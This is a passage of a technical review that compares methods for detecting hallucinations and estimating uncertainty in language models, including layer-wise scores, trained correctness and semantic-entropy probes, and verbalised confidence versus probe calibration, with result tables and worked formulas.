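| LI, all layers | 74.8 | 76.4 | 55.9 | 57.3 |
| Probe, last layer | 51.8 | 59.4 | 55.2 | 56.3 |
| Probe, first layer | 26.1 | 31.0 | 17.0 | 21.1 |

LI clearly outperforms the last-layer probe on SQuAD but leads by only about one point on Natural Questions, where neither method does much better than random guessing would on balanced classes.

The first-layer results are hard to explain, because a layer with no information should give accuracy near chance, not far below it. On Natural Questions, the first-layer probe is right 17.0% of the time, so swapping its two labels would make it right 83.0% of the time, 27 points better than LI. On SQuAD, the swapped probe would reach 73.9%, within a point of LI. The low scores could come from reversed labels or from a probe that did not fit the new data. Until someone explains them, they are poor evidence that LI needs all the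 layers.

Kim et al. observed that some single layers, such as layer 6, separated answerable from unanswerable questions well. They add up all the layers because the useful ones vary. Summing avoids choosing a layer, but it also includes every layer that contributes only noise.

### Sensitivity to the instruction

The first version of the paper illustrates LI with a children's story from CoQA. In the story, a fish called Asta and his friends find a bottle containing a note from a little girl. The text answers "What was the name of the fish?" but does not mention whether the characters were excited.

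| Question | No instruction | Open question with a "don't know" option | "Is this answerable?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What was the name of the fish?" | −6.8 | −0.7 | 0.2 |
| "Were they excited?" | −7.7 | −1.4 | −0.4 |

The answerable question scores higher in every column, by 0.6 to 0.9. But changing the instruction shifts a single question's score by about 7, so the unanswerable question in the last column scores higher than the answerable one in the middle column. A threshold chosen for one instruction is therefore useful only for that instruction.

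Average scores on QuAC follow the same pattern. They are strongly negative without an instruction, between −0.5 and 0 with an open-ended one, and slightly positive with a yes-or-no one. Kim and colleagues conclude that LI measures how ambiguous a prompt is, and that clearer instructions make the model more certain. However, they treat the instruction as part of the question, so the average surprise includes the instruction's fixed words. Some of the rise in scores may come from those words being easy to predict, rather than from the model being more certain about the question.

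The revised text tests this interpretation with a range of instructions, some deliberately irrelevant. Each figure below is an average over 100 QuAC examples.

| Added instruction | Answerable | Unanswerable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you like your answer? | 0.161 | −0.023 | 0.184 |
| Is this question interesting? | 0.031 | −0.008 | 0.039 |
| Always answer NO. | 0.316 | 0.287 | 0.029 |
| Did your family like cappuccino? | 0.180 | 0.155 | 0.025 |
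| Is this question answerable? | 0.322 | 0.321 | 0.001 |

The most relevant instruction produces a gap of only 0.001 between the two groups' average scores, while asking about cappuccino produces a gap 25 times as large. AUROC also depends on how widely the scores vary, so it can't be computed from averages alone, but two groups whose averages differ by 0.001 are normally very hard to tell apart. The tiny gap fits poorly with the SQuAD results, where the same kind of instruction slightly improved accuracy.

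The averages also do not support a simple link between LI and relevance. For answerable questions, "Can you give the correct answer?" scores 0.180, the same as the question about cappuccino. LI changes with the instruction, but these results do not show that it depends on how clear the instruction is.

### A score for the question, before any answer exists

LI depends only on the passage and the question, so if a model answers correctly in one sample and wrongly in the next, both answers have the same LI. The score can at most indicate that a question is risky, and a low value does not mean the model made anything up. As with the filter based on hedge words, the labels in the main experiments describe the questions, not the replies.

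One experiment did sort the scores by the quality of the reply. Kim and colleagues added "Are you certain about the answer?" to 100 QuAC examples. Correct answers to answerable questions had an average LI of 0.467, and wrong ones 0.019. For unanswerable questions, the average was 0.509 when the model rightly declined and −0.058 when it invented an answer. This result is promising for predicting errors, but it conflicts with using low LI as a sign that a question is unanswerable, because the highest average came from unanswerable questions that the model declined. The sample is also small, especially when divided into five groups, the fifth being answerable questions that the model declined.

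LI also needs a passage to remove. For a trivia question with no accompanying text, the two passes are identical and the score is zero. Even with a passage, LI measures whether the text makes the question's words more predictable, not whether it contains the answer. The story about Asta never gives the little girl's age, but it should still make "How old was the little girl?" easier to predict because it makes the words "little girl" more likely. None of the baselines measures surface overlap, such as the share of the question's words that also occur in the passage, so it is unclear how much of the result depends on shared topic and vocabulary.

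*Beyond Surface Statistics* (Wang, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to answers, replacing the passage with the question and the question with a sampled answer. The score is high if seeing the question makes the answer much easier to predict, so it can differ between answers and needs no passage. Wang and colleagues use it for conformal prediction, which returns a set of candidate answers for each question. Labelled examples are used to set the threshold for including an answer so that, for instance, 90% of the sets contain a correct one. This guarantee requires new questions to resemble the labelled ones. They report a better balance between coverage and set size than with scores based on output text, most clearly when the labelled and new questions came from different subjects.

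Kim et al.'s final score averages LI and the share of samples that agree on an answer, so it does not rely on hidden states alone. They first rescale LI within each question, from 0 for the lowest sample to 1 for the highest, which discards any sign that all the candidates are doubtful. Taken literally, the formula can also score a contested answer above a unanimous one in multiple-choice tests, where each sample is a single letter. If all 20 samples are the same letter, the rescaled LI is 0 and the combined score is 0.5. If 12 samples choose A, 8 choose B, and A has the higher LI, then A scores 0.8.

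### Calibration

LI is not a probability, so Kim and colleagues converted it into one with a logistic regression fitted on either 10 or 100 labelled QuAC questions. Calibrated estimates therefore require labels, although ranking by LI does not. The table gives the calibration error for predicting answerability.

| Instruction | Labelled examples | LI | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.365 | 0.451 |
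| None | 100 | 0.187 | 0.398 |
| Yes-or-no | 10 | 0.343 | 0.312 |
| Yes-or-no | 100 | 0.177 | 0.276 |

LI has a lower error than the baseline in three of the four cases, the exception being ten examples with a yes-or-no instruction. Kim and colleagues call the baseline "verbalized", but the model never states a confidence. The baseline uses the log-likelihood of the tokens when there is no instruction and the probability of the token "True" when there is one. The comparison therefore leaves open whether LI is better calibrated than the confidence a model states in words.

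An error of 0.177 is also large. A constant score of 0.5 would have zero error on a test set where half the questions are answerable, as in the main experiments, so LI's lower error is of limited value unless it also ranks the questions well.

### From a fixed sum to a trained classifier

LI treats all layers alike, which makes sense only if the difference between good and bad cases looks similar throughout the model. Some evidence on how the layers differ between right and wrong answers comes from *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* by Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), a separate group from Hazel Kim's. They used tuned lenses to follow the probability of the model's final choice through the layers, testing five models on multiple-choice questions from 11 datasets.

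On average, the probability rose abruptly at the same layers whether the choice was right or wrong, though it stayed somewhat lower for wrong choices afterward. The researchers also recorded the layer at which the model settled on its choice and correlated that layer with error. Of the 85 correlations they list, 81 are positive, meaning that models tended to settle later on wrong answers, but only 27 exceed 0.3. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for just 9% of the variation. They conclude that simple methods based on the path through the layers may not detect uncertainty well.

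Small differences can still be useful in combination. In *TriLens*, Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to weigh the layers instead of adding them up. At each layer, they passed three vectors through the output step: the attention output, the feedforward output, and the resulting hidden state. They then computed the entropy of each set of token probabilities, using the same formula as for semantic entropy but over tokens instead of groups of answers. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, regardless of whether the most likely token is right, while the surprise in LI depends on the token that actually comes next. For example, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 on two tokens give an entropy of only 0.14 bits, but the surprise is 5.6 bits if the less likely token comes next.

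A model with $L$ layers produces $3L$ numbers per example, which is 84 for Qwen2.5-7B and 126 for Gemma-2-9B, compared with thousands in a single hidden state. These numbers go into a logistic regression or a small neural network, trained on examples labelled as correct or hallucinated. Unlike LI, the method requires labels but no passage.

Yang and colleagues tested TriLens on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B with four datasets of up to 10,000 examples, using 80% for training and the rest for testing. They compared it with several other methods, including SAPLMA, a classifier that takes full hidden states as input, and *ICR Probe* (2025), which tracks how much the model's components contribute to each update of the hidden state. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the three models, and the TriLens results use the small neural network as the classifier.

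| Method | HaluEval | SQuAD 2.0 | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output entropy, adjusted for length | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| SAPLMA | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| ICR Probe | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| TriLens | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

TriLens had the best score in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, where SAPLMA scored 0.83 and TriLens 0.81. TriLens scored lower on datasets it wasn't trained on, but still higher than the two rival probes.

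These results support using many layers more strongly than the SQuAD test of LI does. For Qwen2.5-7B on HaluEval, the entropy of the hidden state at the best single layer gave an AUROC of 0.63, while a classifier using the same entropy from every layer reached 0.85. Adding the attention and feedforward entropies raised this to 0.91. The best single layer for Gemma-2-9B was layer 1 on HaluEval and layer 40 on HotpotQA, so a fixed layer would have failed on one of them. A sum over the layers with equal weights might also do poorly, because the informative layers change with the task.

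The exact performance is less certain. The small neural network averages 0.91 over the 12 combinations in the main results, but in a set of control experiments the same type of network with the same features averages 0.87, slightly below the logistic regression's 0.88. All of these exceed ICR Probe's 0.79, so the uncertainty is more about the size of the advantage than whether it exists.

A larger problem is that, for HaluEval and SQuAD 2.0, Yang and colleagues use the labels that come with the dataset. HaluEval supplies both correct and hallucinated answers, and the model under test only processes them. High entropy may then mean that the text is unlike what the model would have written, which is easier to detect than an error in the model's own answer. SQuAD 2.0's labels record whether a question can be answered from the passage, so a result on this dataset may measure how well the method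 detects unanswerable questions rather than wrong answers.

Supplied answers can also differ in length or style, and a classifier could learn these differences. The comparison includes the probability of the text, which did poorly, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75 across the 12 combinations, but it doesn't include a classifier trained on the text alone. Entropies across the layers separate the labelled examples well, but without that baseline we can't tell how much of the information they provide is absent from the text.

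## Probes trained to predict whether an answer is correct

To build a correctness probe, researchers have the model answer questions, mark each answer right or wrong, and fit a small classifier that predicts the mark from the hidden states. TriLens also learns from labelled examples, but for two of its four datasets the labels came with the dataset and did not describe the model's own answers. The basic method for building correctness probes has changed little since 2022, but researchers still disagree about which token and layer to read, and about whether correctness is the best thing to predict.

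### The standard recipe

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, give a full account of the usual procedure:

1. Collect questions with known answers. They used 1,000 per dataset.
2. Let the model answer each question, and mark the answers. They generated one answer at a low temperature (a setting that makes the model nearly always pick its most probable token) and had another language model do the marking.
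3. Store the hidden state of one chosen token at every layer. They used the last token before the answer begins.
4. Divide the questions into separate sets. They used 70% for training, 15% for setting thresholds and 15% for the final test.
5. Fit a regularised logistic regression at each layer and choose the best layer without looking at the test questions. They used cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the probe on four fifths of the training questions and scores it on the remaining fifth.
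6. Refit the probe at that layer on all the training questions, then measure its AUROC on the test questions.

The logistic regression turns a hidden state $h$ into a probability,

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $w$ contains one weight for each number in $h$ and $b$ is a constant. Take a hidden state of only three numbers, $h = (0.8, 0.3, -0.4)$, with weights $w = (1.5, -2.0, 0.5)$ and $b = 0.1$. The sum is $1.2 - 0.6 - 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5$, and $\sigma(0.5)$ is 0.62, so the probe estimates a 62% chance that the answer is correct.

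Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to reduce a penalty of $-\ln p$ for a correct answer and $-\ln(1-p)$ for a wrong one. In the example, these penalties would be 0.47 and 0.97. If the answer was wrong, a training step subtracts a small multiple of $p\,h$ from the weights and the same multiple of $p$ from $b$. With a multiple of 0.5, the weights become (1.25, −2.09, 0.62) and $b$ becomes −0.21. The probe then assigns the same hidden state a probability of 0.48.

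Regularisation adds a second penalty that grows with the size of the weights. It is needed because a probe can have 4,096 weights and only 700 training questions, and a linear classifier with more weights than examples can almost always reproduce its training labels exactly, even if they are random. Testing on held-out questions exposes this overfitting, but only if the researcher didn't also use those questions to choose the layer. If they test 32 layers on those questions and report the best score, that score will be partly due to luck.

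### The first trained estimates

The models in the earliest studies are long out of date, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. Kadavath and colleagues trained the whole language model together with its new P(IK) output, so the hidden states could change to suit the task, whereas a probe in the strict sense leaves them unchanged.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were correct, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". The total penalty for that question is $-20\ln p - 10\ln(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of "I know". It is lowest at $p = 2/3$, so training pushes the prediction toward the fraction of the model's answers that are correct. On new trivia questions, the 52-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.864 and was well calibrated. After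 training on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and Python programming together, its AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.99 on new questions from those four tasks.

P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt, although training had used only questions without added context. When the model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho hall was placed before the question. For mathematics problems, useful hints raised P(IK) and hints taken from other problems lowered it, so extra text alone did not explain the increase.

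A high success rate does not always reflect knowledge. In an example that Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans, a model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about three times in four if it picks a number in that range at random.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a probe without changing the language model. Their method, SAPLMA, is one of the baselines in the TriLens comparison. They wrote 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, mostly by filling templates from tables. For example, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" becomes false when the number comes from another element's row. The probe was a small three-layer neural network that took as input the language model's hidden state as it processed the statement. They tested the probe on each topic after training it on the other five.

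On OPT-6.7b, a Meta model with 32 layers, the classifier averaged 71% accuracy using the best layer, the 20th. Accuracy ranged from 61% on statements about animals to 81% on those about cities and companies. An identical classifier that used sentence vectors from BERT, an older and smaller language model, averaged 54%, as did asking OPT directly after showing it a few labelled examples. The wording alone therefore provided little evidence of whether a statement was true, at least as BERT represented it. Despite the paper's title, the labels record whether a statement is true, not whether the model "believes" it, and the model wrote none of the statements in this test.

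### What hidden states add to output confidence

A probe learns from labels, whereas most measures of output confidence do not, so comparing them directly favours the probe. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, made a fairer comparison by training two classifiers on the same labels. Both were random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. One used only summaries of the token probabilities and entropies, such as the highest and average entropy in the answer, and the other also used the hidden states.

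Each cell of the table gives the AUROC without hidden states, then with them.

| Dataset | Gemma-7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.866, 0.882 | 0.811, 0.897 | 0.861, 0.874 |
| CoQA | 0.737, 0.762 | 0.667, 0.807 | 0.737, 0.769 |
| WMT 2014 (translation) | 0.829, 0.855 | 0.724, 0.779 | 0.724, 0.745 |
| MMLU | 0.776, 0.833 | 0.698, 0.719 | 0.793, 0.830 |

Hidden states improved the ranking in all 12 cases, but the median gain was only about 0.03. The two largest gains, 0.14 and 0.09, both came from Llama 2, the oldest of the three models. Liu and colleagues also had some success using one model's hidden states to score another model's answers, so such a score may not measure the uncertainty of the model that gave the answer.

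They offer a theoretical reason to expect a gain. If a classifier trained on correctness labels has unlimited data, can represent any function, and minimises the penalty used above, its output is exactly the probability of a correct answer given the input. Once that output is known, the input contains no further information about the label. A language model is trained to minimise a penalty on the next token instead, so its hidden states may contain information about errors that its output probabilities lack. This argument shows only that such information is possible, and an experiment is needed to establish whether a given model has any.

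The labels in this experiment were lenient. An answer to a TriviaQA or CoQA question counted as correct if its word-overlap score with the reference was at least 0.3. "George Bush" would count as correct if the reference were "George Washington", because half of the words match.

Liu and colleagues also claim better calibration, but their figures are mixed. They rescaled every method's scores the same way and computed Brier scores for the three datasets other than MMLU. Average token entropy, which needs no trained classifier, had a lower (better) Brier score than the classifier with hidden states in seven of nine cases. The study's evidence for hidden states is therefore mostly about ranking.

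### Labels of correctness or of entropy

Marking answers requires reference answers, which are expensive or unavailable for many kinds of question. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a probe to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness. For each training question, they stored the hidden state from one high-probability answer, sampled ten more answers at a higher temperature, and computed the entropy of their meanings. The trained probe estimates this entropy from a single pass, avoiding the extra sampling, which they estimate takes five to ten times as much computation as an ordinary answer.

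Logistic regression needs two classes, so a threshold splits the entropies into "low" and "high". The threshold is chosen to minimise the sum of squared distances between each entropy and the average of its group. With entropies of 0, 0, 0.33, 1.2 and 1.6, cutting between 0.33 and 1.2 gives a sum of 0.15, and moving the cut one place in either direction raises it above 0.8. The first three questions would be labelled "low" and the other two "high".

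The probes predicted these labels with AUROCs between about 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. One of the best results was for Llama 2 7B on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, where even probes on early layers scored very well. This is probably because many of the questions have yes-or-no answers. Answers to such questions have few possible meanings, so a probe can do well just by recognising this type of question.

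To check for such shortcuts, Kossen and colleagues added a helpful passage to TriviaQA questions. Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates fell too, although its training data included no prompts with passages. This is good evidence against a shortcut, but they did not try an irrelevant passage, as Kadavath and colleagues did with hints, so the probe might have responded partly to the prompt's greater length.

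Probes trained on the two types of label predicted wrong answers about equally well on datasets seen in training, with an average AUROC difference of under 3 points for every model. On datasets not seen in training, probes trained on entropy labels did better by 2 to 11 points. The paper is unclear about how demanding this second test was, because the main text describes training on one dataset and testing on the others, while a figure caption describes training on all datasets except the one used for testing.

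Kossen and colleagues suggest that entropy is easier to predict from hidden states because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on the world and on noisy grading. A correctness probe may learn which subjects the model is bad at, which is of little use elsewhere. Phillips and colleagues' results on newer models partly fit this account. They trained and tested probes on the same datasets, and correctness labels gave a higher AUROC than entropy labels in 9 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Entropy labels did better in the other three, which were three of the four models on BioASQ.

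Entropy labels also have the main weakness of semantic entropy, since an error that the model repeats in every sample is labeled "low". Even a perfect semantic entropy probe would reproduce this mistake, but a correctness probe could learn from such errors because its labels mark them as incorrect.

### Before or after the answer

A probe that reads the last token of the question can flag a question the model may answer wrongly before the model writes anything. It gives every answer to that question the same score, which limits how well it can rank randomly sampled answers. Suppose the model succeeds 90% of the time on half the questions and 50% of the time on the rest. A probe that predicted these rates exactly would have an AUROC of only 0.74 on individual answers, because some answers to the easy questions are wrong and half the answers to the hard ones are right.

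A probe that reads the end of the answer avoids this ceiling, but it can't be used until the model has generated the answer. In experiments by Kossen and colleagues, probes applied before the answer predicted semantic entropy only slightly worse than probes applied at its end. This is expected because semantic entropy is a property of the question rather than of any single answer.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested question-only probes for correctness on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model gave its single most probable answer, so the ceiling from random sampling did not apply. They also used a simpler probe than logistic regression. It needs only the average hidden state for questions the model got right, $\mu_{\text{true}}$, and the average for those it got wrong, $\mu_{\text{false}}$. The score is

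$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert}, \qquad w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}},$$

where $\mu$ is the midpoint between the two averages. With averages of (0.6, 0.1, 0.0) and (0.2, 0.5, 0.2), $w$ is (0.4, −0.4, −0.2), its length is 0.6 and the midpoint is (0.4, 0.3, 0.1). The hidden state from the earlier example, (0.8, 0.3, −0.4), scores 0.26/0.6, or 0.43. This is positive, so the state lies on the side of the correct answers, but the score is not a probability.

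The study included a surface baseline, which most work on probes lacks. For this baseline, a separate OpenAI model converted the text of each question into a vector of 3,072 numbers, and a logistic regression predicted each model's success from that vector alone. The researchers trained both the probe and the baseline on TriviaQA, then tested them without retraining on other datasets, including Cities, which asks which country a city is in. The table gives AUROCs.

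| Model | TriviaQA, text only | TriviaQA, probe | Cities, text only | Cities, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.852 | 0.804 | 0.663 | 0.732 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.759 | 0.826 | 0.672 | 0.880 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.807 | 0.758 | 0.708 | 0.842 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.790 | 0.735 | 0.663 | 0.879 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.846 | 0.796 | 0.710 | 0.880 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.789 | 0.734 | 0.682 | 0.840 |

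On TriviaQA, the text alone predicted success better than the hidden states for five of the six models. An AUROC of 0.80 for a question-only probe therefore does not show that the model has private information about its own ability, because some questions are harder than others and their wording helps predict which ones. The comparison is slightly unfair to the probe, which uses a difference of averages, because the logistic regression used on the text can usually fit its training data more closely.

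The probe's lead on Cities is better evidence that hidden states contain something the text-only predictor missed. The probe also led for every model on questions about birth years. On questions about Olympic gold medals, its lead was large only for Llama 3.3 70B (0.770 against 0.568). The lead was under 0.06 for four other models, and the text-only predictor did better for Qwen 2.5. On the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, the probe scored between 0.50 and 0.60, little or no better than guessing. The hidden state at the end of the question may not contain much about a calculation the model hasn't done yet.

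The probe needed few labels. Training on about 160 questions gave reasonable results, and training on 2,560 matched the full training set of 48,540. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also looked at questions to which a model replied "I don't know" without being invited to. These questions had lower scores than those the model answered wrongly. The researchers had counted such replies as wrong in training, which explains the low scores but not why they were lower than those for other wrong answers.

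### One layer or many

Most of these probes read a single layer, and the best layer is usually past the middle of the model. Azaria and Mitchell's probes on OPT-6.7b averaged 65% accuracy at layer 16, 71% at layer 20 and 64% at the last layer. Liu and colleagues found that the middle layer generally did slightly better than the last. They also found only small differences between reading the final token and averaging over the whole answer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that performance was poor in early layers and levelled off around the midpoint.

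The usual explanation for why probes can do worse on the last layers is that those layers mostly prepare the next token. Kossen and colleagues found some support for this. When answers were a few words long, and the next token was often the answer itself, their probes improved towards the later layers. When answers were full sentences, performance more often peaked in the middle layers, perhaps because the next token then depends more on grammar than on the facts.

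A probe that uses all the layers at once has too many inputs to train on a few thousand labelled answers without heavy regularisation. In Llama 2 7B, 32 layers of 4,096 numbers make 131,072 inputs per token. Liu and colleagues rejected using all the layers for this reason. TriLens avoids the problem by reducing each layer to three entropies, but this discards most of what the vectors contain.

### Combining a probe with semantic entropy

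A correctness probe might therefore catch some of the errors that semantic entropy misses. Phillips and colleagues tested this on four small models released in 2024 and 2025. They sampled ten answers per question for semantic entropy, trained a correctness probe on the state before the answer, and combined the two scores with another logistic regression. These are the AUROCs on TriviaQA:

| Model | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe | Combined |
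|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |

The probe's risk score and semantic entropy were only moderately correlated (0.34 to 0.54), so each contained information the other lacked. The expected benefit is clearest in Qwen3. Many of its answers, including a fair number of wrong ones, had a semantic entropy of exactly zero, and the probe often gave these wrong answers a higher risk.

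The combination had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy alone in only 5 of 12 cases (four models, each tested on three datasets), although Phillips and colleagues describe the improvement in AUROC as consistent. Averaged over the models, the AUROC rose on TriviaQA but fell from 0.760 to 0.744 on BioASQ and from 0.702 to 0.691 on MedicalQA, a set of difficult medical questions. Many of the differences are also too small to interpret, because each test set had only 150 questions and the standard deviations of the AUROCs ranged from about 0.02 to 0.06.

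Combining the probe with semantic entropy can rank answers worse than using semantic entropy alone. The likely cause is that Phillips and colleagues fitted the combination on the same questions as the probe. A probe looks more accurate on its training questions than it is on new ones, so the combination learns to rely on it too heavily. For Ministral on MedicalQA, the combination scored 0.628, much closer to the probe's 0.569 than to semantic entropy's 0.772. They acknowledge the problem but call it mild. Fitting the combination on the probe's predictions for questions it had not seen would remove this bias.

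They also tested a more practical measure, how closely the error rate among delivered answers matched a chosen target. An operator who wants at most 10% of delivered answers to be wrong would set the threshold using the 15% of questions reserved for this purpose. If 16% of the answers delivered on the test set are wrong, the gap is 6 percentage points. The researchers averaged this gap over targets from 5% to 30%. For Ministral on BioASQ, the average gap was 6.1 points with the combination and 7.1 with semantic entropy alone, and the advantage was greatest at strict targets. Across all 12 cases, the combination again came closer to the targets in only five. On the overall trade-off between errors and the share of questions answered, it did better than semantic entropy alone in seven.

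The probe's advantage is much clearer for a system that can generate only one answer per question. Combining the probe with the average token likelihood of that answer raised the AUROC over the likelihood alone in 10 of 12 cases, for example from 0.632 to 0.888 for Qwen3 on TriviaQA. Nearly all of the gain came from the probe, since the combination's AUROC was on average only 0.004 higher than the probe's. With ten samples per question, semantic entropy alone had a higher AUROC than the probe in eight cases and tied in one.

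## Verbalised confidence and probe scores compared on the same answers

A system that generates only one answer can ask the model how confident it is, which is simpler than using a probe. Several studies from 2026 compare the two methods on the same answers. In the most detailed, both methods ranked a forecasting model's answers equally well, but the probe's scores were closer to the true success rates. That advantage matters less if a simple correction to the model's stated confidence would have brought it equally close.

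### A forecasting model and its probe

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of the open model Qwen3-8B trained further to predict news events. Each prompt contains a question, some background and usually five news articles. One question is which court will hold the first hearing for an Irish rapper charged with a terror offence. The model writes out its reasoning, a short answer and then its estimate of the probability that the answer is correct.

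The prompt also explains how the stated probability $p$ affects the model's score, which is $-(1-p)^2$ for a correct answer and $-1-p^2$ for a wrong one. If the true chance of being correct is $q$, the expected score is

$$-q(1-p)^2-(1-q)(1+p^2),$$

which is highest when $p=q$. For an answer with a 70% chance of being correct, stating 0.70 gives an expected score of −0.51 and stating 0.93 gives −0.56, so exaggeration doesn't pay. The model exaggerated anyway. In a test on 296 questions, its stated probabilities averaged about 50%, but only about 37% of its answers were correct.

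For the main comparison, the researchers had another language model mark 3,020 answers, ten to each of 302 questions. Answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together, so these provide less evidence than answers to 3,020 separate questions would.

The probe reads layer 21 of 36 and stops at the end of the reasoning, before the model states its probability. The probes in the previous section mostly read one token, but this one combines all of them. Let $X$ be a matrix with one row for each of the $N$ tokens' hidden states. Two learned matrices, $L$ and $R$, each reduce a row to 64 numbers, and the probe computes

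$$\phi(X)=\frac{1}{N}(XL)^\top(XR).$$

The result is a 64-by-64 grid of averages. Each entry is the product of one number from $L$ and one from $R$, averaged over all tokens. For example, if the first number is 2 and then −2 over two tokens, and the second is 3 and then −3, both average zero, but the entry is 6 because they rise and fall together. A weighted sum of the entries, passed through the same function $\sigma$ as in logistic regression, gives the estimated chance that the answer is correct. The training data was one answer to each of about 52,000 questions, with a tenth held out for validation.

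Sarfati and colleagues chose this design after trying 756 combinations, covering every layer, three ways of combining tokens and seven stopping points. They cite the combinations' scores on the same 3,020 test answers as the reason for their choice, so the reported results for the chosen design may be slightly too high. Neighbouring layers gave similar scores, which suggests that chance had only a small effect.

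### Reading a reliability diagram

The probe and the stated probability had practically identical AUROCs, at 0.756 and 0.758, but the probe had a lower calibration error, at 0.044 compared with 0.093.

A reliability diagram shows which scores contribute to such an error. It plots one point for each bin of scores, and here there are ten bins of equal width. A point's horizontal position is the bin's average score, and its vertical position is the share of the bin's answers that were correct. A calibrated method has all its points on the diagonal.

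Forecasts the model stated at 0.93 came true 70% of the time, and those stated at 0.75 came true 44% of the time, so their points lie 0.23 and 0.31 below the diagonal. Stated probabilities below 0.5 were nearly calibrated. The probe's points stayed close to the diagonal throughout.

In the test on 296 questions, about 22% of answers fell in the top bin. If the share was similar here, that bin alone contributes 0.22 × 0.23, or about 0.05, which is more than half of the total error of 0.093.

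Forecasts stated at 0.93 came true more often than those stated at 0.75, so their order was right. Using the diagram to replace 0.93 with 0.70 and 0.75 with 0.44 would remove much of the error, and this correction doesn't require access to hidden states.

### Giving the stated number labels too

As with output confidence, comparing a trained probe with an untrained stated confidence favours the probe. Training on labels that mark which answers are right tends to bring the probe's average score roughly in line with the model's accuracy, while stated confidence is usually not adjusted in this way.

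One remedy is Platt scaling, which fits a logistic regression to the stated confidence $c$:

$$\hat c=\sigma\!\left(a\ln\frac{c}{1-c}+b\right).$$

A curve through the two points above has $a = 0.73$ and $b = -1.04$. It would turn a stated 0.40 into 0.21, which is too low, because the forecaster's numbers were already nearly right in that range. Isotonic regression suits this case better because it fits a series of steps that never go down, so it can lower the high numbers while leaving the low ones unchanged.

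Platt scaling leaves the ranking of scores unchanged when its slope $a$ is positive, as it was in all 22 combinations of model and task in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026). Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two scores, though it can make them equal.

Recalibration can greatly reduce calibration error. In *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), Platt scaling fitted on half the answers reduced the calibration error of Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA, a set of factual questions, from 0.568 to 0.008 on the other half. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) directly compares recalibrated stated confidence with a linear probe. For Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on one dataset, isotonic regression cut the error of the stated confidence from 0.322 to 0.038, while the probe's error was 0.031.

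The forecasting experiment used the stated probabilities without recalibrating them. The two methods ranked answers equally well, so recalibration would probably have removed most of the gap. In the same paper, Sarfati and colleagues found stronger evidence in favour of hidden states when they tested two general-purpose models, with no special training in forecasting, on 2,960 answers each.

| Model | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe | ECE, stated | ECE, probe |
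|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.287 | 0.054 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.691 | 0.783 | 0.255 | 0.102 |

Both GLM probes ranked answers better than the stated numbers did. However, the models sometimes wrote a draft answer or a probability in their reasoning, which the probe could detect. Without those cases, the probe's lead in AUROC was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.069 to 0.149. For GLM-4.7-Flash it was 0.055, and the interval included zero. So only the GLM-4.5-Air result clearly shows a ranking advantage that rescaling the stated numbers could not provide.

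A test on 580 answers to competition mathematics problems compared a probe with the model's stated confidence, recalibrated by isotonic regression. The answers came from a Qwen3-8B model trained with DCPO, a method that optimises reasoning and stated confidence separately. The probe had an AUROC of 0.929, compared with 0.865 for the best alternative, which used token probabilities. But the recalibrated confidence had a lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 against 0.143).

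### Before and after solving the problem

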